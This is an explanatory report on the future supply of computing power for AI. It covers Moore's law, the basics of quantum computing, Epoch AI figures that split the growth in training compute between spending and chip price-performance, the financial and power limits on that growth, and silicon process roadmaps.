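# Moore's law, quantum computing and the future supply of computing power for AI

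## What do Moore's law, AI compute and quantum computing mean?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Quantum computing uses the quantum states of very small or very cold objects, such as single atoms, in place of ordinary bits. Both matter to forecasts of artificial intelligence because AI has improved largely through developers using more and more computing power. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* that the current boom is often traced to researchers moving neural networks onto graphics chips. Forecasting what AI will be able to do in fifteen years therefore requires estimating how much computing power will be for sale by then, and at what price.

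Silicon transistors cannot shrink forever, and popular accounts often present quantum computers as their successor. The blurb for a podcast by Abe Hirthe goes straight from transistors reaching physical limits to quantum machines that process data at "unimaginable speed". The Simons Foundation's *A Quantum Continuation for Moore's Law?* argues instead that quantum computers are not an answer to the end of Moore's law, because they beat ordinary machines only at very specific tasks. Judging between these views requires knowing what AI developers buy when they buy computing power, and what a quantum computer does differently.

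### Compute

Compute is the amount of calculation done or available. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, such as 0.37 × 1.92. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it measures a rate rather than a total. Writers use "FLOPs" for both, which causes confusion.

A neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers called matrices, and the individual numbers are the network's parameters. When text goes in, software turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and multiplies those lists by one matrix after another. *All About Rooflines*, part of the online AI hardware textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as effectively a long run of matrix multiplications. This is true both of training, when the parameters are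 still changing, and of running the finished model.

The chip computes each entry in the product of two matrices by multiplying a row of the first with a column of the second, pair by pair, and adding up the results. The product of two N-by-N matrices has N² entries, and each requires about N multiplications and N additions, so the full product takes roughly 2N³ FLOP. At N = 1,000, that is two billion operations.

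None of the million entries in that answer depends on any other, so thousands of simple arithmetic units can work on them at once. Chips suited to this are called AI accelerators, and they include GPUs (first designed for computer graphics) and Google's TPUs. Fetching a number from memory often takes longer than multiplying it, but a matrix multiplication uses each fetched number in about N operations, so the arithmetic units spend less time waiting. *How to Scale Your Model* points out that hardly any other algorithm does so much arithmetic per byte. Nvidia's H100, a common AI accelerator, reaches about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

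EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the compute needed to train a model as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. For each parameter and token, two of the six operations pass the token forward through the network, and the other four work backwards from the error to a correction for the parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 200 years at its top speed. Ten thousand H100s would need about a week, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their peak. Running the finished model needs only the forward pass, which takes about 140 billion FLOP per token.

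### Moore's law

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, reasoned that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and package. Past a certain point, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. So at any given time, there is a number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

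Ten years later, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, broke down the growth by source in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, mainly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He thought this cleverness might yield at most another factor of four, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. People now call this revised version Moore's law.

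Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not how fast they switch, how much energy each operation takes or what the chip costs. Hirthe's blurb describes the law as a doubling of performance, which is a common mistake. It is understandable because density, speed and efficiency improved together for decades, until the mid-2000s, and Moore had noticed in 1965 that a smaller circuit can run faster on the same power per unit of area. For AI, the more useful measure is price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. It can rise when transistor counts stall, for instance through better chip design, and more transistors do not always raise it.

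*Quantum Computing* (2019), an assessment by the US National Academies, explains Moore's law as a business cycle rather than a law of physics. Better manufacturing lowered prices, which increased sales, and the revenue paid for the next, harder improvement. Over half a century the cost of a transistor fell by a factor of more than 30 million. The same cycle made it hard for new technologies to compete. Gallium arsenide transistors outperformed silicon ones, and from the mid-1970s many groups tried to build computer chips from them. But they needed better manufacturing to win the sales that would pay for it. Silicon kept improving in the meantime, and the effort failed. A quantum computer industry would also have to start its own cycle while competing with silicon.

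### Two qubits, four amplitudes, one reading

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has a number called an amplitude for each of those values. The square of an amplitude's size is the probability of reading that value. A qubit is in a superposition when both amplitudes are non-zero. Reading the qubit, called measurement, gives 0 or 1 and erases the original amplitudes.

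A qubit differs from a coin hidden under a cup because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative (in general they are complex numbers). Two contributions to the same outcome can therefore cancel or reinforce each other, as waves do. Quantum computing depends on this effect, which is called interference.

Two qubits have four possible readings, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and so four amplitudes. The following example is the smallest interesting case of an algorithm by David Deutsch and Richard Jozsa, which Ronald de Wolf's lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019) work through in general form. A hidden table holds one bit for each reading, and the four bits are guaranteed to be either all the same or two 0s and two 1s. The task is to find out which. In this example, the table is 0, 1, 1, 0.

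| Stage | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a Hadamard gate on each qubit | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| After one look-up in the table | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| After a second Hadamard gate on each qubit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Hadamard gate is an elementary operation that turns a definite 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The look-up then flips the sign of an amplitude wherever the table holds a 1. After this single look-up, the state depends on all four entries, but reading it at this point would be useless because ½ and −½ both square to ¼, so each outcome would come up a quarter of the time whatever the table held.

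The second pair of Hadamard gates makes the signs affect the reading. Each new amplitude is half the sum of the four old ones, with some of the signs reversed. For 00 no signs change, so the new amplitude is ½ × (½ − ½ − ½ + ½) = 0. For 11 the two middle signs flip, so it is ½ × (½ + ½ + ½ + ½) = 1, and the reading is certain to be 11. If the table had held four equal bits, the reading would have been 00 with certainty, so any other reading proves an even split.

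A classical program may need three look-ups to be sure, since the first two can agree by accident. The quantum program needs only one, but it does not reveal the whole table, since 1, 0, 0, 1 would have given the same reading. This advantage depends on requiring certainty. If an occasional mistake is acceptable, as de Wolf points out, a classical program can manage with a few random look-ups, however long the table is.

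### Why n qubits are not 2ⁿ processors

Each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so n qubits have 2ⁿ of them, and fifty qubits have about 10¹⁵. A quantum computer can run a calculation on a superposition of all 2ⁿ inputs in a single pass, but measuring the result returns only one input and its answer, at random. A classical computer could do the same by picking an input at random and running the calculation on it. The field's language encourages the mistaken picture of a separate processor behind each amplitude. For example, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Quantum Technologies* (2026) describes quantum machines as processing a vast number of possibilities at once.

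Running the machine repeatedly to recover the rest does not help, because the number of runs needed grows at least in proportion to the number of amplitudes, and therefore exponentially with the number of qubits (Sevilla and Moreno, 2019, *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*).

De Wolf offers a comparison that I find hard to improve on.

Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, but that doesn't make them equivalent to 2ⁿ processors, since the joint probabilities of n coins also take 2ⁿ numbers to write down. Amplitudes differ from probabilities in that they can be negative, which lets them cancel when they are added. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the challenge as arranging this interference so that wrong answers cancel and the right one is reinforced, without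 knowing the right one beforehand. Researchers can do this for a few problems whose mathematical structure allows it, such as factoring large numbers with Shor's algorithm.

Quantum interference helps very little with some problems. To determine whether a table of N bits contains an even or odd number of 1s, a classical program has to look up all N entries. A quantum program that must never err needs half as many look-ups (Svozil, 2026, *Answer Partitions and Oracle Access Determine Quantum Query Complexity*). For a million entries, that means 500,000 look-ups, whereas a million processors working in parallel would read the whole table in one step. Svozil also examined all 35 ways of dividing the eight possible three-bit tables into two equal groups. Quantum access reduced the number of look-ups needed to tell which group a table belongs to in 20 cases, by at most half, and made no difference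 in the other 15. These proportions do not carry over to larger problems, but the same superposition was available in every case, so the differences came from the question being asked.

A quantum computer is general-purpose in the sense that it can run any classical program, but it has no advantage in doing so. It is worth building because, for certain problems, it is the only known kind of computer that could be exponentially faster than a classical one. That potential speedup is the basis for much of the National Academies' interest in the field. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review predicts that quantum computers will complement classical ones and be used mostly for niche problems.

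### Physical and logical qubits

Unlike the qubits in the table above, real qubits make mistakes, because heat or a stray electric field can act as an unplanned measurement. A physical qubit is one hardware device, such as a trapped atom or a small superconducting circuit. According to Sam Stanwyck of Nvidia in BetaKit's *Has quantum computing reached an inflection point?*, the leading machines make an error in roughly one of every thousand operations, and the applications with the largest advantages need rates many orders of magnitude lower. Engineers therefore spread the information of one qubit over many physical qubits, which together form a logical qubit, and keep correcting the errors that appear. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, each logical qubit takes hundreds to thousands of physical qubits with current methods, and error correction makes up more than 90 per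 cent of what the machine does. Readers therefore can't judge an announcement of "1,000 qubits" without knowing which kind they are. In January 2026 the review put the record at 48 logical qubits, with error rates still far too high for long calculations. Breaking today's public-key encryption would take thousands of logical qubits, and so millions of physical ones.

### Running time and problem size

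According to Aaronson, a quantum computer's advantage depends on the size of the problem, so the common question of how many times faster it will be misses the point. Computer scientists therefore write running time as a function of problem size, usually N, and look at how it grows.

| N | log N | √N | 2ᴺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 10 | about 10³⁰ |
| 10,000 | 13 | 100 | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ |

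Checking every item in an unsorted list of N items takes about N steps. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of N names by repeatedly halving the range takes about log₂ N steps. Trying every setting of N on-off switches takes 2ᴺ steps. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, searches the unsorted list in about √N steps, which is called a quadratic speedup. An exponential speedup is far larger, reducing 2ᴺ steps to something like N², or N steps to log N.

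N is the number of possible settings, which doubles with each extra switch. A hundred switches have about 10³⁰ settings, and a quadratic speedup cuts the search to about 10¹⁵ steps. That is an enormous saving, but the quantum running time still grows exponentially, doubling with every two extra switches.

The notation also leaves out how long each step takes. If a quantum step took a million times as long as a classical one, a quantum search of √N steps would be faster than a classical search of N steps only for lists of more than 10¹² entries.

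## How much of the growth in AI compute comes from better chips?

A developer can get ten times as much compute by waiting for chips that do ten times as much work per dollar, or by spending ten times as much money. A slowdown in Moore's law would directly limit only the first option. The harm to AI progress would therefore depend on how much of the growth in compute so far has come from better chips and how much from bigger budgets.

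The fullest figures are in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute last updated on 5 November 2026.

| Quantity | Growth or size | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× a year | since 2020 |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5× a year | current rate |
| AI chip performance per inflation-adjusted dollar | 1.49× a year | since 2023 |
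| Combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year | since 2024 |
| Largest known data center | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | November 2026 |

A frontier model here is one that ranked among the top five for training compute when it came out. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, so the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, is as fast on paper as 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the growth in training compute is 4× to 6× a year. Josh You acknowledges in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed models are thin after early 2025, so the trend is based mostly on older models.

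### Splitting the growth between money and chips

Better price-performance, meaning more compute per dollar, supplies about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and larger budgets supply the rest. The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the compute each dollar buys. Spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.49, which multiply to about 5.2, close to the observed 5. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up and show how much each contributes. Training compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, and price-performance accounts for 0.17 of the 0.70.

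The split is approximate, partly because the rates cover different periods. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for price-performance runs from 1.36× to 1.66× a year, and You uses a historical rate of about 1.3×. For rates between 1.3× and 1.66×, the share due to chips ranges from 16 to 31 per cent. The growth in costs is also uncertain. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that costs had grown by only 2.4× a year since 2016. The 1.49× rate also applies only to chips. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out, servers, networks and buildings add substantially to the price of a chip, and they may not get cheaper at the same rate.

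Epoch AI has also split the growth by physical quantities instead of dollars, using large models released since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and the length of the training run 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, as before, faster chips account for about 27 per cent of the growth, more chips for 40 per cent and longer runs for a third. The agreement with the first estimate is reassuring but partly accidental, because a faster chip may also cost more.

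Better chips matter more for the AI industry as a whole. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle increased their capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) by about 70 per cent a year between 2023 and early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying 1.70 for spending by 1.49 for better chips gives 2.53, almost exactly the rate at which the computing power of newly sold chips has grown. By this estimate, better chips account for over 40 per cent of the growth.

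Frontier training compute has grown faster than the industry's total because the leading developers have taken a rising share of the world's chips and used them for longer on each model. If training compute grows 5× a year and chip supply 2.5×, the share of the supply that goes into the largest run doubles every year. That share can't keep doubling indefinitely, but it can still grow. The largest run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By one estimate (You), OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running at top speed for a year, those chips could do about a hundred times as much computation as the Grok 4 run.

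### Why price-performance is not Moore's law

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, it rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. This is a short period, and a single change of product accounts for most of the growth. Price-performance improved by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

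A longer comparison gives some support to the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as its P100 did in 2016, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold over nine years, or 1.49× a year.

Doubling every two years would have produced about a 23-fold rise over those nine years, far less than the 200-fold rise in performance. Part of the difference comes from how designers use the transistors. The P100 had no dedicated matrix units, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, while later AI chips devote much of their area to them. Another part comes from putting more silicon in each package. Tony Huang, an analyst at the research firm DIGITIMES, estimates in I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore’s Law Slows* (2025) that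 moving from the 28-nanometre manufacturing process to the far newer A16 would raise compute density about 80-fold. Adding advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon closely enough to work as one chip, would bring the gain to about 320-fold.

AI developers have been moving to shorter number formats, according to Epoch AI, which raises a chip's FLOP/s without adding transistors. A chip can usually multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Epoch's price-performance measure removes this effect by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so the 1.49× excludes it, but a plain count of training FLOP includes it. Hardware may therefore account for somewhat more than a quarter of the growth in training compute. The gain from shorter formats is limited, however, because a number can't have fewer than one bit.

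A chip's performance also depends on memory, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out. A chip that generates text for users often spends its time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6× in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, a measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6×.

Finally, chip prices include profit. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The chip hadn't changed, but after allowing for inflation, a dollar spent on it bought about 25 per cent more performance in 2025. By Epoch's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This overstates the TPU's advantage, because Google pays its manufacturing partners something close to production cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Competition could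 therefore lower the price of compute for some years even if transistors stopped shrinking, but only until the margins were gone.

### How long can spending keep growing?

Budgets, chip factories, electric power and the length of training runs all limit the larger part of the growth.

Run length has the most definite limit. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020. Suppose a developer wants the best model on a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more training but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of e^g a year, a run of L years delivers useful compute in proportion to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch estimates that methods improve by 3× a year and chip price-performance by 1.35×, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. On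 the current trend, runs reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped lengthening, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6× unless developers added chips faster.

Money is a less definite limit, but companies are already running into it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on the year, and $720–740 billion planned for the full year. Operating cash flow, the money a company's business brings in before investment, has grown much more slowly. Epoch estimated that it grew 23 per cent a year at the five largest cloud companies, and projected that their capital expenditure would exceed it around the third quarter of 2026. That quarter's results support the projection.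 Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than came in, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, and only Microsoft among the big four still had cash left over.

Further growth in AI compute will depend heavily on borrowing. Campbell Hutcheson argues in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt, with $34.5 billion for computing systems built on Google's chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centers.

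Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt, and Google gave similar support for the data centers. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on the largest guaranteed portion, but wanted 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and would be repaid after the rest. So credit is available, but much of it depends on the finances of suppliers who profit from the same boom.

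Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing by 4× a year and had reached an annualised rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Two more years at that pace would take it to $640 billion, not far below what the four big technology companies together plan to invest in 2026. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for all the large cloud companies in 2027, which is at most about 60 per cent more than the plans for 2026.

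Leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they began with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. From then on, to keep growing their compute 4× a year, they would have to increase capital expenditure by about 2.7× a year (4 divided by 1.49). You suggests a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, close to 1 per cent of world output. After four years of such growth, annual spending would equal roughly half of today's world output, which would be affordable only if AI accelerated growth across the whole economy.

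Chip production would slow the buildout even if money were unlimited. Besides the logic die that does the arithmetic, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies. The rest of the logic dies went into phones, PCs and other products, and AI companies could outbid their makers. Memory is now the tightest input. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck as AI chips move to newer processes. The physics of transistors doesn't cause any of these shortages, so manufacturers can relieve them by building factories, but that takes years.

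Electric power also limits the growth of AI compute, and better chips help directly by doing more computing per watt. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months over nearly the same period. The largest site's computing power thus grew 3.3× a year and its electric power 2.3×, so each watt supported about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. The largest planned site on Epoch's list is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the doubling time for computing capacity will lengthen from seven months to about eleven.

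Construction takes longer as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, gives lead times of one to two years for a data center costing about $3 billion, two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory, and four to five years for a new one. Investors who want to see returns before they commit more money must therefore wait longer before funding the next expansion. The essay's central estimate is that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year of delay, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The estimate is rough and has exceptions, such as xAI's first Colossus, which was built in 122 days. The essay's forecast was still that training compute would keep growing 5× a year for another one or two years, because developers could shift chips from other uses to training.

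Epoch's publications do not agree on how long the trend will last. According to the dashboard's introduction, current trends appear set to continue through 2030. The earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* calculated that chip production could support a single training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. Starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025, growth of 5× a year would reach the central figure in early 2030. But that calculation covers what factories could make and does not address the argument about lead times, which concerns what investors will order before they have seen a return. With free cash flow already negative at three of the four biggest spenders and memory short through 2027, a slowdown before 2030 looks more likely than not.

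### If chips stopped improving, or budgets stopped growing

The growth rates also show how much would be lost if one source of growth failed and the other kept its pace.

| Scenario | Growth in training compute | Doubling time | Growth over five years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 5.2× a year | 5 months | 3,900× | 4.2 years |
| Chips stop improving, spending continues | 3.5× a year | 6.6 months | 530× | 5.5 years |
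| Spending stays flat, chips keep improving | 1.49× a year | 21 months | 7× | 17 years |

If chips stopped improving but budgets kept growing by 3.5× a year, a thousandfold increase in AI compute would arrive little more than a year late, compared with about thirteen years late if budgets froze while chips kept improving.

In practice, chip progress and spending are linked. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, every increase in compute would need an equal increase in electric power, and power would become a tighter limit than it is now. To keep compute growing at its past rate, developers would also have to increase spending 5× a year instead of 3.5×. Longer training runs would compensate slightly, because with no better chips to wait for, the formula for run length gives a best length of about 11 months instead of 8.6. Flat spending would affect the world's total stock of chips less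 than it would affect the largest training run, because each year's purchases would still add to the chips already installed.

The quarter share also reflects an unusual period. If growth in spending on training fell to 10 per cent a year and chips kept improving at the same rate, better chips would supply about 80 per cent of the remaining growth. Over fifteen years, price-performance growth of 1.49× a year multiplies compute per dollar by about 400, whereas growth of 1.2× a year multiplies it by only 15. A forecast for 2028 therefore depends mainly on budgets, factories and power stations, but one for 2041 depends heavily on how long chips keep improving.

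## How much further can silicon chips improve?

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out why chips could become denser, faster and more efficient at once. If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor of k and lowers its supply voltage by the same factor, its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) also falls by a factor of k, and it can switch k times as often. Switching power is roughly C × V² × f, where C is the capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency, so it falls by a factor of k × k² ÷ k = k². The transistor's area also falls by a factor of k², so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before while holding k² times as many transistors, each running k times as fast. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

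Dennard scaling, which kept heat per square millimetre constant as transistors shrank, ended in the mid-2000s because the supply voltage stopped falling. A transistor is a switch that never turns off completely. At room temperature, the current that leaks through it rises about tenfold for every 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold, the voltage at which it turns on. A lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold, so leakage grows exponentially as the supply voltage falls. Operating voltages have since stayed at or above 0.7 volts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*. With the voltage fixed, a process that doubles the number of transistors and speeds them up in proportion also doubles the heat per square millimetre, so clock speeds stalled. Some desktop processors ran at 3 GHz in 2002, and Nvidia's H100 runs at 1.83 GHz.

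Chip makers responded by making more transistors work at once instead of making each one faster. They put several processor cores on a chip, or thousands on a graphics chip. They also added specialised units that do one kind of arithmetic with little overhead. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which began shipping in 2026, performs 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in its general-purpose 32-bit units and 3.5 × 10¹⁶, about 270 times as many, in the units that multiply matrices of 4-bit numbers.

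Changing the transistor's shape reduced the leakage. Older transistors were flat, with the gate (the electrode that switches them) lying on top of the channel that carries the current. In 2011 Intel introduced the FinFET, whose channel stands up as a fin with the gate on three sides, giving the gate more control over the current. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) show the size of the reduction in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. At a leakage reported for conventional transistors, the 80 billion transistors of an H100 would waste about 520 watts, most of the chip's power budget, compared with about a hundredth of a watt at a leakage reported for FinFETs. The newest processes wrap the gate all the way round thin horizontal sheets of silicon.

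### What manufacturers have announced

Manufacturers name each process after a length, such as 2 nanometres (N2) or 18 angstroms (18A, or 1.8 nanometres), but the names no longer match any dimension on the chip. TSMC (2025) announced its A14 process for 2028, and TSMC (2026) added A13, a slightly smaller version, for 2029. The gains for Intel's 18A, which is already in volume production, come from Intel (2026), while those for its successor, 14A, are projections from Intel's *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced process and packaging technologies* (2025). Designers can take either the extra speed or the power saving in the table below, but not both in full.

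| Process | Compared with | Density | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | N16 | 3× (logic) | up to +30% | −55% | 2018 |
| TSMC N3E | N5 | 1.6× (logic) | +20% | over −30% | 2023 |
| TSMC N2P | N3E | 1.2× (logic) | +18% | −36% | 2026 |
| TSMC A16 | N2P | up to 1.1× (chip) | +8–10% | −15–20% | 2027 |
| TSMC A14 | N2 | over 1.2× (logic) | up to +15% | up to −30% | 2028 |
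| TSMC A13 | A14 | 1.06× | small gain | small gain | 2029 |
| Intel 18A | Intel 3 | 1.3× (chip) | +18% | −38% | 2025 |
| Intel 14A | 18A | 1.3× (chip) | +15–20% | −25–35% | about 2028 |

TSMC planned to have A16 ready for production in 2026 but has delayed it to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. A16's main novelty is backside power delivery. In older chips, power wires and signal wires share the layers above the transistors. Moving the power wires underneath makes room, so circuits can sit closer together even if no part of them shrinks. Intel already does this in 18A and reports that blocks of logic take up 6–11 per cent less area. Samsung, the third maker of leading-edge chips, is also moving towards backside power delivery.

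The most detailed public plan for the years after 2029 comes from imec, a Belgian research institute where the large chip makers jointly develop future processes. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports two dimensions for each generation: the distance between neighbouring gates and the height of a standard cell (the block from which designers assemble logic). Their product is a common proxy for the area a piece of logic takes up.

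| Generation | Year | Gate spacing × cell height | Density relative to N2 | If density doubled every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 48 × 132 nm | 1 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 nm | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 nm | 1.5 | about 7 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 × 80 nm | 1.9 | 16 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 nm | 2.4 | about 38 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 nm | 3.2 | 91 |

Under this plan, density doubles about every seven and a half years, or grows roughly 10 per cent a year. Gate spacing stops shrinking after A10. From A7 on, most of the gain comes from a structure called a CFET, which vertically stacks the two kinds of transistor that every logic circuit needs. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes a working laboratory device from 2024, so mass production in 2033 is still a forecast.

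TSMC's logic density has grown more slowly since N5. From N16 to N7 it tripled in about three years, slightly faster than doubling every two years. TSMC claims a further factor of 1.6 for N3E over N5, and about 1.2 for each of the next two steps. Together, these gains multiply logic density by 2.3 between N5 in 2020 and A14 in 2028, compared with 16 if it doubled every two years. Intel's two steps of 1.3 together give a factor of 1.7 in about four years, compared with 4 at the old rate.

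These figures overstate the gains from newer processes, because they cover only logic, which is one part of a chip. SRAM, the memory built into the chip, has almost stopped shrinking. N3E's SRAM cell is the same size as N5's, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a blogger's review of their own 2021 forecast, which missed how serious this problem would become. N2 then raised SRAM density to about 38 megabits per square millimetre (TSMC's *Logic*), a gain of just under 20 per cent. TSMC's density figures for whole chips assume a standard mix of 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent SRAM and 20 per cent analog circuits, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* explains. By that measure, N3E's gain over N5 falls from 1.6 times to about 1.3, and N2P's gain falls from 1.2 times to 1.15. The slowdown in SRAM especially affects AI accelerators, because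 keeping data in SRAM avoids slow, inefficient access to external memory.

### Leakage, wires, heat, memory and lithography

Leakage still limits how far the voltage can be lowered. Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve it, and going to 0.2 volts would cut it twelvefold. Ho and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts, but at that voltage a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, which is too little for reliable logic. Circuit studies found the lowest energy per operation near 0.2 volts. Below that, circuits become so slow that the extra leakage during each operation outweighs the energy saved on switching. Another analysis puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, because each transistor also has to deliver enough current to switch the next one quickly. Gate length has a limit too,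 because electrons tunnel through the barrier that should stop them if the gate is too short. Published estimates of the shortest workable gate range from 0.5 to 3 nanometres.

Shrinking makes transistors faster, but not wires. A signal's delay along a wire is proportional to the wire's resistance times its capacitance. If a wire becomes half as thick, half as wide and half as long, its resistance doubles and its capacitance halves, so the delay stays the same. If the wire still has to cross the whole chip, its length can't shrink, so its resistance quadruples, its capacitance stays the same and the delay quadruples. Wire capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, according to industry roadmaps that Ho and colleagues compared. imec is working on replacing copper in the finest wires with ruthenium or molybdenum, and backside power helps by leaving more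 room for signal wires.

Heat limits how tightly engineers can pack circuits that are all busy at once. An H100 draws 700 watts. A Blackwell Ultra draws 1,400, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, but it has two compute dies (separate pieces of silicon) instead of one, so the power per square centimetre of compute silicon has stayed just under 90 watts. Stacking one busy layer of logic on another would roughly double that figure, and heat from the lower layer would have to escape through the upper one. Backside power also makes cooling harder, because the process removes most of the silicon that used to spread the heat. Intel has eased this problem in a revised version of 18A, whose hottest spots warm up by as much as 40 per cent less.

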